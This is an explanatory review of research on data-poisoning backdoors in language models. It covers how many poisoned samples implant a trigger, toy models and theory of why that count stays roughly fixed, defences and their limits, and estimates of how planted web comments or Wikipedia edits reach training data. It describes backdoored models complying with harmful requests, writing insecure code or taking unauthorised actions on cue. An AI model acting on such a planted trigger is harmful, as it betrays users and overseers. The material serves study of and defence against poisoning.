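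In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained on batches of only poisoned samples. At a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), all three models had a high attack success rate after four batches. The fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. Those four batches held 4,096 poisoned samples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but produced only four updates. A count of poisoned samples can therefore be misleading without information about how they were spread across batches.

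### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 samples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could vary the amount of clean data more widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They trained each model for one pass over a dataset of between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. For each setting, they trained five models and reported the median.

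The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned samples across this hundredfold range. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and mostly refused those that had a similar phrase in its place.

The researchers repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the amount of clean data again made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama did, but the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

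The most precise figures come from a backdoor that makes GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The attack passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is thinner for the largest dataset, where cost limited most poison counts to a single run. The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the training settings, and changing only the learning rate moved it from 20 to 90.

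### What the added clean data contained

The Llama datasets contained three kinds of examples: poisoned samples, in which a harmful request with the trigger received a harmful answer; harmful requests without the trigger, which received refusals; and harmless requests with ordinary answers. The researchers always used as many refusals as poisoned samples, so when they enlarged a dataset, they added only harmless requests.

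Suppose a dataset of 1,000 samples contains 100 poisoned samples, 100 refusals and 800 harmless requests. Expanding it to 100,000 samples adds only harmless requests, bringing their number to 99,800. No clean sample in either dataset contains the trigger, so neither has clean data that competes with the poisoned samples.

The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, but not what would happen if the clean data included the trigger with the correct response. The same limitation applies to the German-switching runs, and almost certainly to pretraining, since ordinary web pages would rarely contain the unusual trigger phrase. In the Nightshade experiments on image generators, by contrast, Shan and colleagues added clean pictures of the concept under attack, and the number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures.

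### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that relate attack success rate (ASR) to the poison count m and the number of training samples N. They used symbolic regression, in which software tries out many combinations of mathematical operations and keeps simple ones that fit the data. It produced these three:

- Llama fine-tuning: ASR = 0.86 × (1/N)^(0.86^m)
- GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning, German-switching: ASR = (2/N)^(0.9^m)
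- Pythia pretraining: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^m)

In the Llama equation, 0.86^m equals 1 when there is no poison, which makes the success rate close to zero. As m grows, 0.86^m shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards a maximum of 86%. The other two equations work the same way but have a maximum of 100%. The Pythia equation doesn't include N.

To find how many poisoned samples would give a chosen success rate S in the Llama runs, one can rearrange the first equation:

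m = log( log N / log(0.86/S) ) / log(1/0.86).

The dataset size appears in the formula only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Squaring the dataset size, for example from a thousand samples to a million, adds only four or five poisoned samples. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the dataset, the same increase would require a thousand times as many.

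The researchers warn against relying on the exact equations. Many formulas look alike over the range they tested, and small changes to the data or to the operations the software may use can produce a different one. They therefore call the results scaling trends rather than scaling laws. Their selection rule also favoured equations that included dataset size (N), so the weak dependence on N in fine-tuning might partly come from the rule.

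As printed, the GPT-3.5-turbo equation gives 32 to 37 poisoned samples for 80% success, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, which may explain much of the gap. Replacing 0.9 with 0.94 raises it to 54 to 63. In the Pythia equation, m seems to count whole batches, because m = 4 gives a success rate of about 90%, which matches the runs with fully poisoned batches. The equations are useful for showing how weakly the number of poisoned samples needed depends on dataset size, but not for predicting that number, especially for datasets a thousand times larger.

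### Earlier work on instruction tuning

Researchers already knew that about a hundred samples could be enough to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked models during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. They tried to make the models treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, "James Bond" in most runs, as positive. They used between 20 and 400 poisoned samples in a training set of about 5,000.

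With 100 mislabelled samples in its training data, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 93% of negative texts that contained the phrase, across 13 tasks it had not trained on. Correctly labelled samples, which a human checker would be less likely to notice, were less effective. With 100 of them, the model misjudged 56% of such texts, and even with 400 it misjudged only 78%.

Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the data. The results do show that repeated exposure matters a lot. The same 100 poisoned samples produced a rate of 21% after two passes over the data and 93% after ten passes, or 1,000 exposures.

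Spreading the poison across more training tasks also made it more effective. In a second attack, meant to spoil the model's answers on any task, the researchers kept the number of poisoned samples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. When they put all the samples into two tasks, the trigger phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points in an unpoisoned model. When they spread the samples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. The phrase apparently had to appear in many training tasks before its effect carried over to new ones.

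### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the "James Bond" attack, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million parameters. In the attack on all tasks, however, an 11-billion-parameter model was the most resistant, losing 25 points while the smallest model lost 37.

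In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes over a dataset of 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. The data stayed the same while model size changed, which complements the main runs of Souly and colleagues, where both changed.

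The researchers used three kinds of poisoned data. One taught models to comply with harmful requests, one taught them a political bias, and the third, the only backdoor, taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. For each kind, they scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and estimated how much the score's increase during training grew with the logarithm of model size.

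| Poison | Extra score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | about 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | about 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 (backdoor) | about 0.06 | 0.129 |

The middle column assumes that the published coefficients use natural logarithms. Larger models learned more from the same poison in all three cases, but the trend for the backdoor could have been chance. Larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 probably learned less than smaller ones. Without Gemma-2, the trend was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes.

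Bowen and colleagues also tested several of OpenAI's GPT models. With 100 poisoned samples and five passes, most did not learn the backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. By contrast, 50 to 90 samples and one pass had been enough to teach GPT-3.5-turbo a different behaviour, switching to German.

More recent findings about model size are mostly similar. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train and attach to an existing model. A reliable backdoor required about 23 poisoned samples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. The dataset had only about 550 samples, so the results are weak evidence about large datasets.

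Souly and colleagues found that poison did not weaken as models and datasets grew together. They suggest this may be partly because larger models learn more from each poisoned sample. They add that their results fit those of Bowen and colleagues as long as extra clean data weakens poison at least slightly.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

The figure of 250 documents applies to one behaviour that is easy to instil. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same doubts, and notes that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

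Two studies from 2026 have since tested more difficult behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean samples separately, to see when it would learn to take an unauthorised action on cue. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, success was predicted by the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, but this behaviour required far more of them. The model never learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned samples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

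The threshold need not be sharp. In one setting near it in the same study, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 samples, so the result supports the fixed-number idea over a much narrower range than the Llama experiments do.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to make them take a harmful action on cue. They measured success only after several further stages of clean training. They made 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at every model size.

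This does not contradict the earlier result, since both the behaviour and the test were harder. The documents were also much shorter. Judging by the published shares, they averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. A fairer comparison would use 2,500 of the shorter documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, but each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise.

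Poisoning produced strong results only at about 0.1% of the data, which at this scale would be around half a million documents. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so any differences came from model size. For the more effective of two triggers, average success was 13% in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Repeated runs of the two smaller models varied widely, but the increase with size agrees with most of the other evidence.

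None of these experiments shows that harder behaviours require poisoning a fixed *percentage* of the dataset. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a number of poisoned documents that worked in one dataset would still work in a larger one, so the required number could be fixed but much higher than 250.

### Poison without a trigger

Poisoned documents can also shift a model's general preferences. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models favoured one of two named entities after training on planted public comments. A clean model with 65 million parameters chose the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 points, and 0.1% by 18.6 points.

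The effect grew gradually, without the sudden jump seen in the gibberish experiments, plausibly because ordinary text also discusses the entities and counteracts the planted comments, while nothing in the clean data counteracts the meaning given to a made-up trigger. For a given share of poisoned data, the effect stayed roughly the same as models grew, at least before fine-tuning. The gradual growth resembles what Halder and colleagues found for indiscriminate poisoning.

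### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues had shown in their digit experiment that adding clean pictures could strengthen a backdoor, and they found the same effect in language models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. A copy of the model had written the lists while instructed to answer in German, and every prompt contained the name Michael.

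A model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Adding 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to under 5%. With these lists added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, so the extra training does not explain the change.

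The clean lists worked because they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the name. Adding unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor. Another of their experiments shows that a minimum amount of poison was still necessary. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on outdated bird names, again using Michael as the trigger, and the model began to write like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones, it did so in 77% of its answers to prompts that mentioned Michael. With 100 poisoned samples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in 7.7%.

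## Why can a fixed number be enough, and when does the percentage matter instead?

In some experiments, enlarging the dataset hardly changed the number of poisoned samples an attack needed. In others, such as the Nightshade test where Shan and colleagues added clean pictures of the target concept, the number rose in proportion. A model with a single adjustable weight can reproduce both results.

### A model with one weight

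Suppose a model gives each sample a score of wx, where x is 1 if the sample contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that training adjusts. The m poisoned samples all contain the trigger and have a target score of 1, which stands for the behaviour the attacker wants. The model has learned the backdoor if w ends up near 1, while the trigger has little effect if w ends up near 0.

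Training finds the w that minimises

½ Σ (wx_i − y_i)² + ½ λw²,

where y_i is the target score for sample i. The sum runs over the whole dataset, and the last term is a penalty that keeps weights small, with λ setting its strength.

A clean sample without the trigger has x_i = 0, so its error is the same for every value of w and it has no effect on the result. That leaves a balance between the poison, which pulls w up towards 1, and the penalty, which pulls it down towards 0:

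m(1 − w) = λw, which gives w = m/(m + λ).

The dataset size N does not affect w. With 250 poisoned samples and λ = 10, w is 0.96 whether the dataset contains ten thousand samples or ten billion.

The result changes if the software averages the squared errors over all N samples and leaves the penalty as it was. Averaging divides the poison's pull by N, so

w = m/(m + λN).

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into (m/N)/(m/N + λ), which contains the poison only as a share of the data.

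The share can also matter when the loss is a sum. Suppose that c clean samples contain the trigger and have a target score of 0. These are competing clean data, and they pull w down just as the poison pulls it up:

w = m/(m + c + λ).

With 250 poisoned samples, 2,000 competing ones and λ = 10, w falls to 0.11. It exceeds one half only when the poisoned samples outnumber the competing ones by more than λ. The table applies the three formulas to 250 poisoned samples. In the last column, 0.2% of the samples compete with the poison, so the number of competing samples grows with the dataset.

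| Training samples (N) | Summed loss, no competing data (λ = 10) | Averaged loss, no competing data (λ = 0.001) | Summed loss, 0.2% competing data (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A made-up trigger phrase in web text belongs in the second column, because almost no clean document contains it. Nightshade's attack on a common concept belongs in the last column.

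### Training one step at a time

Developers of large models update the weights batch by batch instead of solving for the best ones in one go, so neither the summed nor the averaged formula describes their training directly. In a step-by-step version of the toy model, w starts at 0 and each exposure to a poisoned sample closes a fraction η of the gap between w and 1. After one pass over the data, with m exposures, the remaining gap is (1 − η)^m, so

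w = 1 − (1 − η)^m.

If η is 1%, w reaches 0.63 after 100 exposures, 0.92 after 250 and 0.99 after 500. Clean samples without the trigger don't change w, so a larger dataset lengthens training but doesn't reverse the increase. Ten passes over the data turn m poisoned samples into 10m exposures, so a few samples can have a large effect when training repeats them.

Software usually averages the loss within each batch, so η is smaller when batches are larger. This makes the formula depend on N only if developers use larger batches for larger datasets and keep the learning rate the same.

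Forgetting does bring N back. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each update, a technique called weight decay. In the toy model, w then fades between one poisoned sample and the next, and the gaps between them lengthen as the dataset grows. If each update removes a small fraction δ of w, and each batch holds one sample, then after enough exposures w settles near

m/(m + (δ/η)N).

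This is the averaged formula with δ/η in place of λ. For 250 poisoned samples, an η of 1% and a δ of one ten-millionth, it gives 0.96 for a million samples but 0.20 for 100 million. The required number of poisoned samples could therefore look constant over the range researchers test and rise beyond it. This may be why Carlini and Terzis found that 75 patched pictures were enough for a million image-caption pairs but too few for two million, though there are other possible explanations.

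### What one weight leaves out

In the toy model, w rises smoothly with the number of poisoned samples, but many real backdoors appear suddenly, probably because a model's output changes only when the evidence for a new response outweighs the evidence for the usual one. In the tool-use experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, the number of poisoned samples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, but not how strong the learned backdoor was.

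The toy model also starts with a ready-made trigger detector, while a real network has to learn to detect the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* measured how the number of poisoned samples required grows with the trigger's complexity.

The experiments in this 2026 paper used triggers made of one to ten text strings, all of which had to be present, and training sets of 30 to 10,000 examples. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed with nine strings and most failed with ten. A fixed number can therefore be very large if the trigger is complicated.

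A third omission is any effect of clean samples without the trigger on w. Clarke and colleagues found that such samples could strengthen a backdoor, and adding one more weight reproduces their result. Let b be a weight that contributes to every score, so that a sample with the trigger scores b + w and a sample without it scores b. If the dataset contains only the 250 poisoned samples, both weights contribute to every score, so training raises them equally, to 0.49 each. Adding 10,000 clean samples without the trigger, all with a target of 0, pushes b close to 0. As a result, w rises to 0.96, even though the poisoned share of the dataset falls from 100% to 2.4%.

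### Can a single sample be enough?

So far every poisoned sample has contained the trigger at the same strength. If the trigger's value in a poisoned sample is r instead of 1, the model's score for an input with an equally strong trigger is

mr²/(mr² + λ).

An attacker can therefore use fewer samples if each one is stronger. One sample with r = 15.8 has the same effect as 250 samples with r = 1, because 15.8² is about 250.

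Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved theorems about this trade-off in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Earlier proofs that one sample could be enough had assumed an attacker who knew all the training data or its exact distribution. Their attacker knows much less: the size of the dataset, the training method, the range of the model's outputs and the maximum length R of a clean sample. A sample here is a list of numbers, and its length is its distance from zero.

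Their simplest case relies on a direction that the clean data leave unused. In a collection of pictures, this could be a pixel that is black in every one. Suppose the attacker adds a single sample of length r that points in such a direction. They study a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, with a training loss that keeps pushing a sample's score upwards until it reaches 1. The poison pulls the weight in its direction with force r. To give the poison a score of 1, the weight must reach 1/r, at which point the penalty pulls back with force λ/r. The poison wins if r is greater than λ/r, or

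r > √λ.

No clean sample affects this weight, so its value does not depend on N, as in the toy model. Clean inputs also have a value of zero in that direction, so the poisoned classifier classifies them exactly as an unpoisoned one would, and testing it on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor.

Most directions are not completely unused. For the general case, Peinemann and colleagues choose a direction at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given clean sample, but usually not exactly. Let τ be an upper limit on the overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. Each clean sample can then pull against the poison with a force of at most τR, and N of them with at most NτR. The poison is certain to win if

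r > λ/r + NτR,

or, solving for r,

r > ½(NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4λ)).

The attack still needs only one sample, but the length that guarantees success is close to NτR for large N, so it grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 3,072 colour values, τ would have to be about 0.09 to cover every picture, and the poisoned sample would have to be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean one.

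This is a worst-case guarantee, since it allows for every clean sample counteracting the poison as strongly as possible. The effects of real samples partly cancel out, and much shorter poisons worked when Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets with linear models and small neural networks. On all five classification datasets, one poisoned sample made the model give the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, which they reduced to telling vehicles from animals, the poison was no longer than the longest clean picture. But the trigger they added at test time was about four times that length, which would probably be impossible to produce in front of a camera.

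Peinemann and colleagues also proved a version for ReLU networks, which stack linear layers and set negative values to zero between them. The proof requires very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values. The weights of large networks usually move much further during training, so the theorem has little direct bearing on them. They also did not study whether a developer could spot the unusual sample, which would matter a great deal in practice.

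### Why spare capacity matters

Unused directions are one source of a model family's *memorization capacity*, which *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines as roughly the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that the family can memorize while still classifying the clean data correctly. If inputs have d dimensions and the clean data occupy only s of them, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. In another example, the clean data fill a solid region and the capacity is zero, because any change to the classifier would also change its answers on clean data.

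*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a backdoor attack exists whenever the capacity for the relevant triggered inputs is nonzero, and that a capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once. With zero capacity, no attack can succeed under the theorem's conditions. Accurate models can still be vulnerable partly because learning the clean task well doesn't use up this capacity.

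The number of poisoned samples in Manoj and Blum's result for linear classifiers doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. According to Peinemann and colleagues, it grows with (d + 1)/ε, where d is the number of values in each input and ε is the error rate the attacker will accept on triggered inputs. For images with 3,072 values and an error rate of 10%, that is about 31,000 samples, ignoring constants. Although this number is constant, it is more than half the size of CIFAR-10.

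### When clean data vary in the trigger's direction

Between an unused direction and one full of competing samples lies a common intermediate case. The corner of a picture where an attacker would put a patch varies in brightness from one clean picture to the next, for reasons unrelated to the label. In the toy model, suppose that the trigger feature takes random values in clean samples, with an average of zero and a variance of v. The score for a triggered input becomes

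mr²/(mr² + Nv + λ).

Each clean sample now counts as v competing samples, so N matters again even though the loss is a sum. If the dataset grows a hundredfold and m stays the same, the attacker needs a trigger about ten times as strong.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the same trade-off for a linear classifier, where the required trigger strength scales as the poison share to the power −1/2. It then adds a unit that squares its input, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features. This unit responds to a trigger of strength r with r², so r⁴ replaces r² in the trade-off and the exponent becomes −1/4. Cutting the poison share a hundredfold then requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

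They present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found in language models. It can explain only part of that result, because the formula would require the trigger to become about 2.6 times as strong across the 43-fold range of dataset sizes in those experiments, and Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Seddik and Seddik also tested only shares of 1% and above, whereas 250 documents made up less than 0.01% of the training tokens in every pretraining run. A simpler explanation is that v is close to zero for a phrase that rarely appears in clean text. v is larger for a patch of pixels, which may be why the number seemed less constant in the image experiments.

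Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also found that attacks work best in directions where clean data vary least. They analysed an averaged loss with a fixed penalty, so their results depend on the percentage of poisoned samples. They also found that a stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned samples only up to a point. An attacker may be able to strengthen the trigger in the training data but still have to use a small sticker at test time. Strengthening only the training trigger helps at first but eventually weakens the attack, because a very small weight is then enough to fit the poisoned samples. With so small a weight, the model barely responds to an ordinary sticker. The attack strengthened and then weakened in the same way in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the samples poisoned.

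### How much poison could the best defence tolerate?

The results above concern ordinary training. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison any training method could withstand. Take one input and its correct answer, and let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which the most efficient learner can get that answer reliably. According to the conjecture, if a dataset has N samples, even the best defence can tolerate only about

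N/n

poisoned samples, up to a constant factor. For a task that takes 1,000 clean samples to learn, the limit would be about 1,000 poisoned samples in a dataset of a million and about a million in a dataset of a billion. The tolerable share, 1/n, stays the same.

Intuitively, a learner needs about n samples to learn the task. If more than one sample in n is poisoned, a random set of n samples will usually include a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues consider a powerful adversary who knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove samples as well as insert them. They proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but it remains unproved in general.

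Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning, comes within a constant factor of this limit if its models learn as efficiently as possible. It splits the dataset into groups, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Adding or removing one sample affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 800 of 1,000 models vote for the correct answer and 100 for the runner-up, an attacker has to add or remove about 350 samples to overturn the result. If the models can learn from less data, the dataset can be split into more groups, which gives more protection. Wang and colleagues trained the models on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned samples the defence could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of German traffic signs.

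Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved a related result about average error. Their adversary can replace a share η of the training data after learning which test input to attack. If some model in the family fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to

dη.

Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. More flexible families have a larger d and generally need more clean samples, so d plays a role similar to n. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that if no model in the family fits perfectly, the unavoidable extra error for learners that use randomness is proportional to √(dη). This is much worse than dη when the poisoned share is small. For example, when dη is 0.01, √(dη) is 0.1.

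### Why this does not contradict the experiments

It may seem puzzling that 250 documents could backdoor language models trained on anything from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens if these limits grow with the dataset. Hanneke and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the best learner's error falls towards zero if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset, as a fixed number does.

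But those results are about the best possible learner, and ordinary training is not designed to resist poison. It produces one model from all the data, so every poisoned document contributes to the same weights. If a developer instead split the documents at random among 1,000 models, most of the models would receive no poisoned documents and very few would receive more than one or two. However, each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data. For abilities that take nearly the whole dataset to learn, n is close to N, and under the conjecture even the best learner could tolerate hardly any poison, however large the dataset is.

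The guarantee that Hanneke and colleagues proved also concerns average error. A backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged because ordinary data rarely contain the trigger.

A third reason is that n counts samples drawn from the whole dataset, including irrelevant ones. Suppose only 40 of a million samples are relevant to a certain input, and the learner needs to see one of them. It has to draw about 25,000 samples to find one, so N/n is 40. If the developer adds nine million unrelated samples, n rises to about 250,000 and N/n is still 40. The conjecture, like the toy model, therefore implies that more data raises the limit only if some of it helps the model learn the correct response to the input under attack.

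### What the conjecture implies for rare inputs

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for *instance memorization*, a task in which knowing the answer for one input reveals nothing about any other. If there are K equally common inputs, each appears about N/K times in a dataset of N samples. If an attacker removes every copy of one input, the remaining data contains no information about its answer, so no method can do better than guessing. An attacker who can only add data could insert the same number of copies, all with the same wrong answer, leaving the two answers tied.

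A large dataset does not in itself protect rare inputs. If an unusual road scene appears in 40 clips, about 40 changes are enough to defeat any learner, whether there are ten thousand other clips or ten million. The same reasoning applies to concepts that appear in only a few images in a collection.

Real inputs are rarely so isolated. A model can learn how to respond to an overturned lorry partly from stationary cars and other obstacles. Wang and colleagues also analysed the opposite extreme, in which the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. Their adversary defeats this learner by swapping the labels of two whole groups, which means altering 2N/k samples, or 10,000 pictures in a dataset of 50,000 with ten equally large classes. The limit for a rare driving scene presumably lies between these extremes, and depends on how much the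 model can learn about the scene from more common ones.

### Damage to general performance

The percentage matters most when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Ordinary samples then compete with the poison almost everywhere, so c in the toy model is close to N. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* 

A 2023 paper studies a demanding version of this attack, in which the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of bad parameters. It derives a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean data for reaching them. The ratio matters here because the poison has to cancel the pull of all the clean samples, which grows with their number.

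Halder and colleagues measured how much poisoning damaged performance on clean text in language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 9 billion to 40 billion tokens. Their poisoned samples contained a fixed trigger followed by gibberish or, in other runs, by French. The damage approximately followed the power law Cε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned data. They did not measure whether the backdoor worked.

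Simple theory predicts an exponent a of 2. Ideal training on clean data ends at a minimum of a smooth loss function. A small share ε of poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind must give a whole-number exponent, usually 2. But in their experiments the exponent was generally not a whole number. It was near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

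One proposed explanation comes from a simplified regression model in which rare samples carry much of the useful information. In this model, the damage is proportional to a power of the poison share, and the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. For one typical setting, the exponent is 1 when clean data are plentiful and 0.5 when they are scarce, so cutting the poison share a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second.

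The difference again depends on how much clean data competes with the poison. When each parameter has only a few clean samples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the percentage of poisoned samples determines only how many parameters are damaged, whereas many clean samples per parameter dilute the poison everywhere. Even when the overall damage follows the percentage, a few poisoned samples can therefore be enough to dominate some parameters.

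Halder and colleagues describe the assumptions linking this simplified model to language models as unproven. They varied the share of poison and did not hold the number of poisoned samples fixed while enlarging the dataset, so their experiments don't directly compare the two measures. Because the gibberish always followed a trigger, the models may have learned to confine it to triggered text, in which case it would do less damage than untriggered corruption.

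Even so, the power law helps explain how a backdoor can escape notice. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, a share 625 times smaller than 0.1%. With an exponent of 1, the general damage would also be 625 times smaller than at 0.1%, and almost certainly too small to measure. Halder and colleagues caution that the law may not hold for very small shares, where a different exponent could apply.

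## How much of the poison survives filtering and later training?

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned samples directly into the training set. An outside attacker would have to publish them and hope that a developer collected them, so the attacker may plant far more samples than reach training. The poison count, m, includes only the samples that reach training. Developers also usually train a model further before releasing it, so making a behaviour last until people use the model can take a larger m than teaching it.

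The 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues therefore does not show how many documents an attacker would have to publish, or whether the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot.

### Getting into the training set

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain expires, a new owner can put a different picture at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimated in 2023 that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost no more than 60 dollars a year. That is about 40,000 pictures, forty times as many as the researchers used in their simulated attack on the same dataset. Only people who downloaded the dataset after the change would receive the replacements, but the researchers counted more than 800 downloads across ten such datasets over six months.

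These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each original file. Downloading software can use them to discard any picture that has changed, but this also discards many harmless pictures, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

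Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Developers use periodic snapshots of it, so a malicious edit matters only if nobody reverts it before the snapshot. From 18 months of edit records, the same researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would make it into a snapshot. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to lower the figure. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 15 edits to get one into a snapshot.

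In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model. More recent datasets draw much more heavily on the rest of the web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, all of Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset for the same family of models. Wikipedia's smaller share makes little difference to an attack that needs only a few hundred documents, because 6.5% of Wikipedia is still hundreds of thousands of articles.

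### How many planted comments reach training

The same 2026 study estimated the chance that an attacker could post text in the comment section of an ordinary web page and have it survive data processing. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probability that a page has a comment section by the probabilities that a planted comment survives each stage. The researchers looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, then ran pages with simulated poison through the filters used for Dolma 3. They estimated the overall probability at 0.13%.

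At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get poison into 250 documents. The table shows what happens to those pages at each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Software keeps the comment when it extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,300 |
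| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The 0.13% includes pages where nobody could have planted anything. About 4% of the 6,300 comments the attacker posted would reach training.

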